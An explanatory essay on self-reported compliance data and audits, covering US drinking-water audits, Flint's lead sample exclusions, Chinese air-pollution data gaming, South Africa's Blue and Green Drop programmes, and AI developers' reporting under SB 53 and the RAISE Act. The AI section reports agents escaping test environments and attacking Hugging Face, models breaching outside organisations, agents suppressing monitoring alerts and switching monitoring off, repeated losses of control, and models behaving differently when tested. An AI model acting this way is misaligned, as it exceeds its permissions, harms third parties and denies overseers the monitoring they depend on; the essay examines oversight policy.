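Even when a supplier honestly reports a bad result, the state may not treat it as a violation. For years the EPA sent auditors to the states to compare suppliers' test results with the violations the states reported. GAO's *Drinking Water* (2011) analysed these data verification audits. It separated health-based violations, such as exceeding a limit or failing to treat the water properly, from monitoring violations, such as skipping a test, filing late or failing to warn the public in time.

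GAO estimated that officials in the 14 states the EPA audited in 2009 had failed to report, or had misreported, 26 per cent of health-based violations. This estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 12 to 40 per cent. For monitoring violations the figure was 84 per cent, or about 54,600 violations.

Earlier audits had found the same problem, with 49 per cent of health-based violations missing or wrong in 2002–04 and 20 per cent in 2007. GAO warned against treating the fall and the slight rise that followed as a trend, because the auditors had visited different states and the analysis of the earliest audits had combined three years.

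In 2009, 91 per cent of the errors in data on health-based violations arose because the state wrongly decided whether a violation had occurred, usually by failing to record one. The other 9 per cent arose while data were moving between the state and federal databases. When GAO surveyed 41 state and federal officials and representatives of state regulators, most blamed inadequate training and staffing. One EPA official also mentioned "sympathy", meaning that a state might overlook a violation it did not consider a major health problem. This is closer to leniency than to fraud, but it affects the national figures in the same way because the violation is missing from them.

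The missing monitoring violations mattered because, in the audited data, systems with monitoring violations were significantly more likely to also have health-based violations. A supplier that skips its nitrate test cannot tell whether its water contains too much nitrate, which can make infants seriously ill.

The EPA also overlooked some of the worst suppliers because violations were missing from the federal database. The agency gave each supplier points for its unresolved violations and targeted suppliers with 11 or more points. One supplier in Vermont had 3 points in the database, but 173 after GAO added the violations auditors had found.

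These audits could not catch invented results or samples from unusually clean taps, because the auditors started from what suppliers had filed. The 26 per cent is therefore an estimate of the share of violations that went missing after suppliers had reported them, and it does not include violations that suppliers concealed.

Nobody can say whether the figure is better today. The EPA stopped the audits in 2010 for lack of funds, carried out a few more, and had stopped again by 2013. Its regional staff then took over reviewing state programmes. *EPA Is Taking Steps to Improve State Drinking Water Program Reviews* (2017), by the EPA Office of Inspector General, examined 12 of these newer reviews. Seven of them covered fewer than half of the eight sets of rules that the old audits had covered, and the review of Maryland covered only the rule on lead and copper.

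GAO recommended in 2011 that the EPA resume the audits, and still listed the recommendation as open in April 2026. The EPA told GAO in 2022 that it did not plan to resume them. It is building a new database instead, which should reduce transfer errors, but these were the smaller part of the problem.

The EPA still publishes national figures from the states' reports. According to its *Compliance Evaluation of Community Water Systems in the United States* (2024), about 94 per cent of community water systems reported no health-based violations in the 2021 financial year. The agency cautions that a system without a reported violation is not necessarily in full compliance. Given the auditors' most recent findings, that caution deserves more attention than it usually gets.

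### Two missing samples in Flint

In 2014 officials in Flint, Michigan, switched the city's water supply from Detroit's system to the Flint River to save money. They did not treat the river water properly to prevent corrosion, and it dissolved lead from the city's old pipes (CBS News, *Watchdog Report Urges EPA To Heighten Oversight*).

American water suppliers test for lead in a sample of homes. A supplier exceeds the action level of 15 ppb if more than 10 per cent of the samples are above it. This is not a violation, but it can oblige the supplier to warn the public, take more samples and improve its treatment.

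Flint collected 71 samples in the first half of 2015. Their 90th percentile is the 64th lowest result, because 0.9 × 71 is 63.9. That result, also the eighth highest, was 18 ppb, which was over the action level.

State officials then had the city leave out two samples. One was the highest of all, at 104 ppb, and came from a home with a water filter. The other, at 20 ppb, came from a business. With 69 samples left, the 90th percentile was the 62nd lowest result, which is again the eighth highest. Removing the two samples had moved the result that was previously tenth highest, 11 ppb, into that position.

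| | All samples | After the exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of samples | 71 | 69 |
| Samples above 15 ppb | 8 | 6 |
| Share above 15 ppb | 11.3 per cent | 8.7 per cent |
| 90th percentile | 18 ppb | 11 ppb |

Removing fewer than 3 per cent of the samples had brought the city under the limit. No one had to change a laboratory result.

The City of Flint's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2015), the official explanation to residents, gave the figure of 11 ppb and stated that the city was meeting state and federal guidelines. One of the questions was whether the city had used every sample it got back. The answer listed the conditions a sample had to meet, including that it could not come from a home with a filter, but did not mention that officials had left out two results or what the figure would have been with them.

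The ban on filters makes sense when it prevents a supplier from testing unusually clean water. Here it removed the city's worst result. The officials may have thought they were applying the rules as written, or they may have been looking for a way to get under the limit. A better rule would have required the city to publish both figures and the reason for each exclusion, so residents could judge for themselves.

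The remaining samples also had problems. The city told residents that it tested specifically at homes with lead service connections, but its records of those connections were too poor to support that claim. In the first half of 2016, with the problem public and testing under much closer scrutiny, the 90th-percentile lead level was 20 ppb, according to State of Michigan figures.

Flint's figures have continued to change for reasons unrelated to the quality of its water, though the reasons are now less questionable. Its 90th percentile lead level rose from 3 ppb in the first half of 2021 to 7 ppb in the second. The State of Michigan's *Flint enters 6th straight year of compliance with water standards for lead* (2022) attributes the increase to the city's replacement of most of the lead pipes serving homes. Those homes no longer qualified for testing, so the city had added more non-residential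 buildings to its sample.

The result also depends on which litre is tested. Michigan now requires suppliers to collect the first litre from the tap, which reflects the plumbing inside the building, and the fifth, which better reflects the pipe in the street. For one round of testing, Michigan EGLE's *Flint maintains compliance with lead standards during major water infrastructure upgrades* (2022) gives a 90th percentile of 10 ppb using only the first litres and 4 ppb using only the fifth. The state uses the higher result from each site, a sensible way to stop anyone from choosing the lower one.

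Flint's reported lead figure fell from 10 ppb to 1 ppb in the first half of 2024. In its *EGLE* announcement, the city said that earlier rounds had included more businesses and that the new figure better represented homes where people regularly use the water. The city is probably right, but a resident who saw only the two numbers would conclude that the water had become ten times cleaner in six months.

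### Chinese air and the blue-sky day

Outsiders discovered the Flint exclusions by comparing two versions of the same list. Researchers studying air pollution in China had no such list, so they looked for signs of manipulation in the published figures.

China's central government has long used performance targets to evaluate and promote local officials. From 2000 it also published a daily air pollution index for major cities, calling any day with an index of 100 or less a "blue sky day". Chen, Jin and colleagues explain in *Gaming in Air Pollution Data* that from 2003 a city needed at least 80 per cent blue-sky days in a year, among other things, to qualify as a national model city for environmental protection. The government raised this to 85 per cent in 2007. A city close to the required percentage therefore had a lot to gain from reporting an index of 100 instead of 101, even though the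 difference in air quality was imperceptible.

If a city reports honestly, it should have roughly as many days with an index just above 100 as just below. Suppose that over several years it reports 60 days between 96 and 100, but only 15 between 101 and 105. The weather does not produce a sudden drop exactly at the cutoff used for an award, so the most likely explanation is that someone has lowered the reported index on some days to 100 or below.

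Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, applied a statistical version of this test to daily data from 2001 to 2010, concentrating on PM10 (airborne particles less than 10 micrometres across). About half of the cities had a suspicious break at the cut-off. They also found that suspicious reports tended to fall on days when they would be hardest to detect, which is hard to explain as carelessness.

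A city could produce a break honestly by closing factories on days when it expected to end up slightly over the limit, but it would have to control the air very precisely to finish at 99 so often and at 102 so rarely. More importantly, the test detects only manipulation around the cut-off. A city that took 20 per cent off every reading would show no break, so the other half of the cities were not necessarily honest.

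A change in technology later let researchers estimate the total amount of under-reporting. In 2012 the central government announced a network of automatic monitors that would send readings straight to Beijing and to the public in real time. *E vs G*, a study of how this policy affected company accounts, points out that local authorities could then no longer report only the cleaner days or hours.

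In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared the pollution reported at 654 monitoring stations in 123 cities immediately before and after each city switched to the new system. There is no reason to expect real pollution to jump on the day a city changes its monitor. Because the cities switched on different dates, a single spell of bad weather or a national policy could not explain a jump in all of them either.

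Reported PM10 rose by 35 per cent immediately after monitoring was automated and stayed higher. On average, a city that had been reporting 100 micrograms per cubic metre would have begun reporting about 135. According to Greenstone and colleagues, satellite measurements showed no change in actual air quality, so the old figures had been about a quarter too low.

It is harder to say how much of that quarter was deliberate. More polluted cities under-reported more, as one would expect if officials were trying to meet targets. Richer cities under-reported less, perhaps because their officials were under less pressure to manipulate the figures, or perhaps because the cities had better equipment and technicians. The two studies are more convincing together, because poor equipment might explain readings that were too low in general, but not why they pile up just below 100.

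The false figures probably affected people's health as well as officials' careers. After automation, online searches for face masks tripled and searches for air filters rose by 20 per cent. Searches are only a proxy for purchases, but Greenstone and colleagues note that they predict them well. Apparently, many people would have taken more precautions earlier if they had known how polluted the air was.

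Manipulation continued after monitoring was automated. Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) reports that police in Xi'an arrested five local environmental officials in October 2016 for sabotaging air monitors, including by stuffing cotton yarn into their pipes. The yarn filtered the air before it reached the sensor, so the monitor accurately measured air that was cleaner than the air outside. Because the sensor was working correctly, someone had to look inside the pipe to discover the tampering.

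## How AI developers report on themselves

A frontier developer tests its models on its own computers, so outsiders learn the results mainly from what the developer writes. The police in Xi'an, by contrast, could visit the air monitor and look inside the pipe. SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new model, file summaries of the risk from using their models internally, and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act will require the same reports from January 2027.

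### Who receives each report

In California the confidential reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. In New York they will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The main terms below come from the text of SB 53 in AGORA and from Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*.

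| Report | Recipient | Deadline | What the developer may leave out | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Anyone, on the developer's website | At or before release | Trade secrets, and details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The report, with a description of any redactions |
| Summary of risk from internal use | The state office | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Anything beyond a summary | Nothing |
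| Critical safety incident report | The state office | California: 15 days. New York: 72 hours. Both: 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Anything beyond a short, plain statement | In California, combined and anonymous information once a year |

A smaller developer's transparency report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, along with a web address and a way to contact the company. It does not have to include any safety results.

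The duty to publish begins when a developer makes a model available to a third party, unless it does so mainly for evaluation. So a company can use a powerful model internally for months before it has to publish a transparency report on it. The summaries of internal risk partly fill this gap, but only for the state. The Office of Emergency Services must let only staff with a specific need to know see them, and they are exempt from California's public records law. The office's annual report has to cover incidents but not these summaries, so an outsider may never find out whether a developer filed one.

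The Legislature justified the secrecy by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That reason is sensible for a report describing exactly how a model escaped its controls, but less convincing for basic facts such as how many reports each company has filed.

Under SB 53, developers redact their own transparency reports. They must explain the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law does not require anyone to check whether the reason is good, although the unredacted version would still exist if the state sued within that time.

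New York's law goes further in two ways. Large developers will have to register with the state, name their main owners and renew the registration every two years, and the state will publish a list of registered developers. The Department of Financial Services also has broad power to write rules under the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It could use that power to require more detailed reports without new legislation.

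### Why a test result is hard to check

AI developers can decide what counts as a test, because neither law requires any particular one, as Gluck notes. A water supplier can't do this for lead, though it may choose to sample a tap that is likely to give a good result. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that the tests are not really external to the models, because developers train models in ways that improve their scores. Sometimes tests also enter the training data by accident. OpenAI disclosed in its technical report on GPT-4 that this had happened with several standard tests, which is like giving a student the exam questions in advance.

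Developers also change their methods from one model to the next. Once models get nearly every question right, developers need a harder test. But if last year's model scored 90 per cent on the old test and this year's model scored 40 per cent on the new one, a reader can't tell how much more capable the new model is. Running both models on both tests would help, though SB 53 doesn't require it.

Results also depend on how hard the tester tries. Suppose a model succeeds at a simulated cyberattack in one attempt out of ten. A tester who runs it once will probably see it fail, while one who allows ten independent attempts has a 65 per cent chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Better instructions or software tools could raise the figure further. Both testers could report honestly, but a reader who sees only "the model failed" needs to know how many attempts it had, because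 a criminal can usually try more than once.

An AI model may detect a test and behave differently even if no one designed it to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests.

Outsiders can usually test only the released version of an AI model, with its refusals in place, unless the developer grants deeper access. Evidence from ordinary use could show whether earlier tests predicted a model's behaviour, but it is also scarce. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring after release remained underdeveloped.

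### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold.

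The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI then failed to apply all the safeguards that came with the rating. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the safeguards in question were for misalignment, in which a model deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* names safeguards such as training the model to refuse malicious requests and redirecting suspicious traffic to a less capable model, which guard against misuse by users rather than misalignment.

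OpenAI replied that it did not need the misalignment safeguards, because the framework required them only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the system card. It added that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But it said it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy.

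The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode had read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

Public documents show that OpenAI gave the model the High rating and relied on a condition that it spelled out only in the system card. They do not establish whether the model had long-range autonomy, because the full test records and the experts' discussions are internal to OpenAI. A court would have to decide which reading of the framework was right. When Nolan asked the California Attorney General's office whether it was investigating, the office would neither confirm nor deny it.

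The ambiguity could matter legally. SB 53 forbids large developers from making misleading statements about their compliance, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. It separately penalises developers that fail to follow their own frameworks, with no such exception. Courts often interpret an unclear insurance policy in favour of the policyholder rather than the insurer that wrote it. The same approach would be reasonable here, since a developer that benefits from its own vague wording has little reason to improve it.

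The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. The attack involved the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, which reportedly operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. That is a strong question to ask about the later models, but their behaviour doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same autonomy five months earlier.

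Some experts thought the models had even reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards. Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer specific questions about this. Johnston thought a plain reading supported the experts, but admitted that the company could argue otherwise. The threshold refers to previously unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws the models had exploited were varied enough to qualify.

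### What outsiders can tell from public documents

A later allegation depends less on hidden evidence, because anyone can check it by reading OpenAI's system cards. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, under which each new model should receive a risk level from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* reports that in September the Midas Project said the system cards for GPT-5.6, its preview version and GPT-6 Astra omitted these levels.

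OpenAI denied breaking the law. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the basis of its approach. It said the newer document explained how its practices met regulatory requirements. The Midas Project replied that the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment for loss of control.

The system cards don't show whether OpenAI assigned the risk levels privately. But SB 53 requires the transparency report to summarise the results of assessments made under the developer's framework. If the risk levels are among those results, OpenAI would have trouble explaining why it left them out. The case also shows a problem with letting a company publish two overlapping frameworks, because people can disagree about which one it has to follow.

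*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is a more systematic attempt to check whether leading AI companies have kept the commitments they began making in 2023. Its evidence includes the companies' own safety policies, progress updates and product documentation.

What companies publish about themselves is better evidence for some promises than for others. If a company promises to publish a safety policy, anyone can see whether it has done so. If it promises to protect its model weights (the numbers that determine how a model works) from theft, it has a good reason not to describe its defences in detail, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether it has kept the promise.

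Greater openness would not remove the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found in many frameworks. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the rule was open to interpretation, and outsiders could not see the test records.

### How the 2026 incidents became known

Hugging Face discovered that it had been attacked before OpenAI learned that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found its agents' probable role on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. OpenAI then told the public quickly, announcing the incident on 21 July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

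The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that one incident in the lawsuit, access to non-public data on Australian government websites, took place in June. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

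Other incidents became known because companies went back and looked for them. In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Meta has also said that its systems broke into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off the monitoring itself.

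In October the Attorney General's office subpoenaed OpenAI. According to the state, the company then told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The public learned this on 16 November, when the state filed its lawsuit. NPR reports that the figure was higher than any that OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outsiders had found.

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the Attorney General called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK points out that these were losses of control that OpenAI itself had reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some could have been trivial. The state says it couldn't find out more because OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and sent mostly public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications with outsiders.

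OpenAI disputes this account. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since July to understand the problem, including publishing technical and independent reports. Its reports may well be more detailed than its competitors', but the public had no count of its losses of control until the state legally compelled the company to answer questions.

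### Would a shorter deadline help?

SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report most of these events at all. The law counts only the following as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it

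Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so unless the damage approached $1 billion, the state would probably have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI itself. An agent can escape a test environment and copy another company's files without deceiving its developer if nobody is watching. Whether OpenAI filed a report anyway is not public, because incident reports are exempt from the public records law.

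OpenAI has also suggested that the law covers too little. In August it proposed that California amend SB 53 to require companies to monitor models for potentially serious incidents during training and testing. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI vuole maggiori controlli sui modelli AI* reports that these incidents would include behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That description fits the attack on Hugging Face much better than anything in the law's current definition.

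The experts Governor Newsom asked for recommendations proposed in November that California expand incident reporting and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters. Fifteen days is a long time when agents may still be attacking someone. SB 53 already lets developers file an amended report, so they could correct any mistakes made in a hurried one.

A shorter deadline would still have made little difference to the Hugging Face case. The deadline is counted from when a developer discovers an incident, and OpenAI announced this one the day after finding that its agents were probably responsible. The delay came before anyone at the company had noticed the incident. A developer with poor monitoring discovers fewer incidents, so it has fewer to report and can easily meet a 48-hour deadline.

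SB 53 doesn't define "discover" either, as Mondaq pointed out in January 2026. Suppose a company sees strange network traffic on Monday and confirms on Friday that an agent has escaped. A 48-hour deadline would expire on Wednesday if counted from Monday, but on Sunday if counted from Friday. New York's version is clearer, since its 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

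Expanding the definition of an incident and requiring developers to monitor their agents would therefore do more than the shorter deadline alone.

### Employees who speak up

Employees can tell the state about problems that their company has missed or left out of its reports. SB 53 bars a developer from punishing certain employees for warning the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to investigate or correct the problem, and from using a contract to silence them. These protections apply if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

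Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on any investigation. They must share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, but must not share a report with anyone accused in it. If an employee shows in court that their warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

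The main weakness of these protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains a company's servers might be the first to notice that test agents are sending data to an outside website, but would not qualify unless managing such risks was part of the job. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

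"Illusion" is perhaps too strong, because California's general whistleblower law still applies to other employees who report violations of SB 53. The engineer would therefore have some protection if the company had broken the law. Employees have less protection when they report dangers that break no rule, and these could be common when companies write the rules themselves. SB 53 also does not protect an employee who goes to a journalist.

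The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Gluck. California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, NPR reports. The governor's experts want to extend the state's whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, who may know as much about a company's testing as its current staff. The changes CalMatters lists would not help current employees who don't work on safety, such as the engineer who noticed the traffic.

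## How a central authority audits local bodies

Unlike the outsiders in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a national authority that audits a town can usually demand the test records by law. But a country's towns produce far more records each year than its auditors could read.

### From choosing a town to publishing the result

The authority first chooses which towns to audit. If it picks towns at random, it can estimate how common false reporting is across the country. If it picks towns that look suspicious, such as those whose results never vary, it will probably find more problems per visit, but it can't assume that other towns have as many.

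The auditor then traces a sample of figures between the town's report and the laboratory's records. The auditor can ask for the laboratory certificate behind each reported figure, which exposes results that somebody invented or altered. To find results that somebody left out, the auditor can start from the laboratory's list and check that every test appears in the report. In the hypothetical town whose operator reported clean repeats, an auditor who started from the report could have checked all 120 results and found nothing wrong.

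Records can also be consistent but misleading, so some auditors take fresh measurements. Suppose a town reports that 97 per cent of its samples were clean, but an auditor takes ten new samples and finds two contaminated. If the town's figure were right, an auditor would find two or more contaminated samples in ten only 3 or 4 per cent of the time. The result is a good reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that the town lied, because a pipe may have burst the week before.

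Next, the auditor looks at how the town produces its figures, including who can edit the database and whether anyone reviews the numbers before the town submits them. Weak controls suggest that errors extend beyond the sampled records.

Finally, the authority publishes its finding. It may correct the town's figure, attach a warning to it or give the town a score. A correction is the most useful to residents, because they learn from a warning only that the figure may be wrong.

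### How many records to check

If a share *q* of the records is false, a record drawn at random has a probability of 1 − *q* of being true. The probability that all *n* records in a sample are true is (1 − *q*)^*n*, so the probability of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

When one record in ten is false, a sample of 22 gives 1 − 0.9^22, or about 90 per cent.

| Share of records that are false | Sample needed for a 90 per cent chance | Sample needed for a 95 per cent chance |
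|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 11 | 14 |
| 10 per cent | 22 | 29 |
| 5 per cent | 45 | 59 |
| 1 per cent | 230 | 299 |

The total number of records has little effect on the chance of finding a false one. A sample of 22 works about as well for a city with 500,000 records as for a town with 5,000. The chance is slightly higher for very small files, because the auditor never draws the same record twice. If 12 out of 120 records are false, a sample of 22 will include at least one of them about 92 per cent of the time.

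Rare falsehoods are much harder to find, and a few can decide whether a town passes. In Flint, officials got the city under the lead limit by leaving out two of 71 samples. An auditor who drew 22 of the 71 at random would have had only about a 53 per cent chance of picking at least one of those two. A better audit would have examined every exclusion and every result close to the limit, and sampled the rest at random.

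The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every false record in the sample. If a tenth of all records are false and the auditor misses half of the false ones, the auditor needs to check 45 records instead of 22. Finding one false record shows that there is a problem, but not how large it is. Estimating its size takes a bigger sample. GAO's estimate of unreported American drinking-water violations, for example, had a wide margin of error.

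### South Africa's Blue Drop and Green Drop

South Africa's Department of Water and Sanitation tries to audit every municipality that provides water services. In 2008, after outbreaks of waterborne disease in the town of Delmas and elsewhere, it created the Blue Drop programme for drinking water and the Green Drop programme for wastewater.

The Department of Water and Sanitation's *Green Drop Report* (2022) covers plants run by the Department of Public Works, many of them at prisons and police stations. Under the procedure it describes, whoever runs a plant must upload its test results every month to an online database, the Integrated Regulatory Information System. The tests must come from an accredited laboratory or one that performs acceptably in proficiency testing, where many laboratories analyse the same material and compare their results.

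For the audit, the operator also assembles a portfolio of evidence, such as staff qualifications, maintenance plans and budgets. A panel of two or three wastewater professionals, who have passed an examination to become inspectors, assesses this evidence and then visits one or two sites to check whether the condition of the equipment matches the documents. The department tells operators the date and criteria in advance and runs meetings to help them prepare. This helps municipalities that want to improve, but it also gives careless ones time to tidy up.

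Each wastewater system gets a score out of 100, made up as follows:

| Area | Weight | Examples of what inspectors look for |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity management | 15 | Qualified operators and engineers |
| Environmental management | 15 | A risk plan, regular monitoring, a credible laboratory |
| Financial management | 20 | A budget for each system and proof of spending |
| Technical management | 20 | Flow measurements and annual inspections of plants and sewers |
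| Effluent and sludge compliance | 30 | Monthly data, a permit and discharges within the limits |

Inspectors can add up to 15 points for strengths such as staff training and subtract up to 15 for failures such as a long-running sewage spill. A system that scores at least 90 can earn Green Drop certification, and one below 31 is in a "critical state". Withholding or falsifying information disqualifies a system.

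The Blue Drop scorecard covers a similar set of five areas, according to Cape Business News' *Western Cape municipalities are making progress with safe drinking water*, but a system must score at least 95 per cent to be certified.

### Good documents and dirty water

Thirty of the 100 basic Green Drop points are for effluent and sludge. A well-documented plant could therefore get a respectable score while discharging filthy water. A plant with perfectly clean discharge but no other documentation would get at most 30 points before bonuses, one too few to avoid the critical category.

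The department recognised part of this problem. If a system scores 90 or more but less than 90 per cent of its effluent results meet the microbiological or chemical limits, the department cuts its score to 89 and calls it a Green Drop "contender". The Department of Water and Sanitation's *Green Drop Report 2022* (2022) lists 23 systems that qualified for certification and 30 contenders. More than half of the 53 systems that initially scored high enough for certification therefore did not meet the effluent requirement.

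It makes sense to give points for documents, since a plant with clean effluent today but no maintenance budget is likely to have dirty effluent in a few years. The department also says it deliberately judges a whole year of management instead of relying on a few random samples. But this makes the inspectors depend heavily on the municipality's own samples, which a site visit does little to check. Visiting inspectors score things like the condition of equipment, safety defects and the operators' knowledge, but their scoring does not include a fresh test of the effluent.

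Missing measurements can make even simple national figures unreliable. Of the 115 systems run by the Department of Public Works, 70 did not measure their inflow. Recorded inflow was 46 per cent of total design capacity, but the Department of Water and Sanitation acknowledges that the spare capacity calculated from this figure is inaccurate.

Alongside the score, the department calculates a risk rating for each treatment plant:

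risk = (*A* × *B*) + *C* + *D*

*A* stands for the plant's design capacity, *B* for how much of that capacity it uses, *C* for the number of effluent measures that fail and *D* for gaps in technical skills. The department converts each into points and expresses the total as a percentage of the plant's worst possible total, so a plant with 17 points out of a possible 20 has a rating of 85 per cent. Because *A* and *B* are multiplied, overloading a large plant raises the rating more than overloading a small one. The rating reflects the plant's physical condition more directly than the Green Drop score does, but it still uses figures the operator supplies.

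### What the latest rounds found

The latest full Green Drop audit covers 848 municipal systems in the 2023–24 financial year. According to the Department of Water and Sanitation's *Water and Sanitation crowns Steve Tshwete Local Municipality* (2026), 396 of them (47 per cent) were in a critical state, up from 334 (39 per cent) in the 2022 report. The number of certified municipal systems fell from 22 to 14.

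Some municipalities improved a great deal. Chief Albert Luthuli, in Mpumalanga province, rose from 11 to 71 per cent. But Johannesburg, which has far more resources than most, fell from 91 per cent in 2011 to below 50 per cent, according to allAfrica's *Johannesburg Sewerage Treatment Fails Green Drop Assessment*.

The most recent full Blue Drop audit, published in 2023, also had bad results. Only 26 drinking-water systems earned certification, down from 44 in 2014, and the number in a critical state rose from 174 to 277, as SAnews' *Mchunu reaffirms commitment to deliver quality water services* reports. Most worryingly, the share of systems with poor or bad microbiological results rose from 5 per cent in 2014 to 46 per cent in 2023, according to the Department of Water and Sanitation's *Release of the Full Blue and No Drop Reports*.

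Scores from different years should be compared with care, because the department changes its criteria each cycle and warns municipalities that the same evidence will not earn the same score. The microbiological results depend less on the scorecard, but they could still be affected by how the department treats missing data. Fourteen water authorities sent the department no water-quality results or other evidence of testing, according to Engineering News' *Country's water quality deteriorates since 2014, nonrevenue water rockets*. Putting a supplier that doesn't test in the worst category would be reasonable, but the rating would not show that its water contained bacteria.

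Drinking water has since improved slightly. A smaller risk assessment in 2025 found 7.9 per cent of systems at critical risk, down from 9.9 per cent, according to the Parliament of South Africa.

In December 2025 the country's Auditor-General presented a separate report on the water sector to a parliamentary committee. It found that 46 per cent of municipalities had unsafe drinking-water systems and that 99 per cent of wastewater plants failed at least one quality standard (Parliament of South Africa, 2025). The report is only partly independent confirmation of the department's results, because the Mail & Guardian notes that its findings draw on the Blue Drop and Green Drop assessments. An error in the municipalities' original data could therefore appear in both.

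### The years without reports

The department published Green Drop reports from 2009 to 2013, then nothing comparable until 2022. The Blue Drop reports had a similar gap between 2014 and 2023. During those years, residents no longer had scores for comparing their town with others.

Wastewater treatment seems to have improved before the gap. Bizcommunity, a trade publication, reported a notable fall in the national average risk rating after the Green Drop programme began. But the risk rating for municipal plants then rose from 65.4 per cent in 2013 to 70.1 per cent in 2021, and the share of municipal systems in a critical state rose from 29 to 39 per cent.

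Many municipalities lacked money and engineers, which new scores would not have supplied, though they may also have stopped trying once nobody was publishing their scores. If the lack of published scores had been the main cause of the decline, wastewater systems would probably have recovered somewhat once publication resumed, but they got worse. The year covered by the newest audit began about fifteen months after the 2022 report, which is perhaps too soon to rebuild a treatment plant but long enough to write a repair plan. By 2023, half of the municipalities with critical wastewater systems had still failed to develop and carry out plans to improve them, according to Green Building Africa's *Deterioration in drinking water in South Africa*.

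The gap damaged the audits themselves. With no results for eight years, the department could not tell when a plant began to fail, so it had to treat the 2022 report as a new baseline. The reports still arrive late. The audit of the year that ended in June 2024 came out 21 months later, on 31 March 2026, so residents were reading about plants that might since have been repaired or have collapsed.

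### Correcting reports during the audit

South African municipalities also publish annual performance reports, which compare their results with the targets they set. The Auditor-General checks these reports for usefulness and reliability. A useful report lets residents judge whether the municipality delivered the services it is responsible for, and a reliable one supports its claims with evidence.

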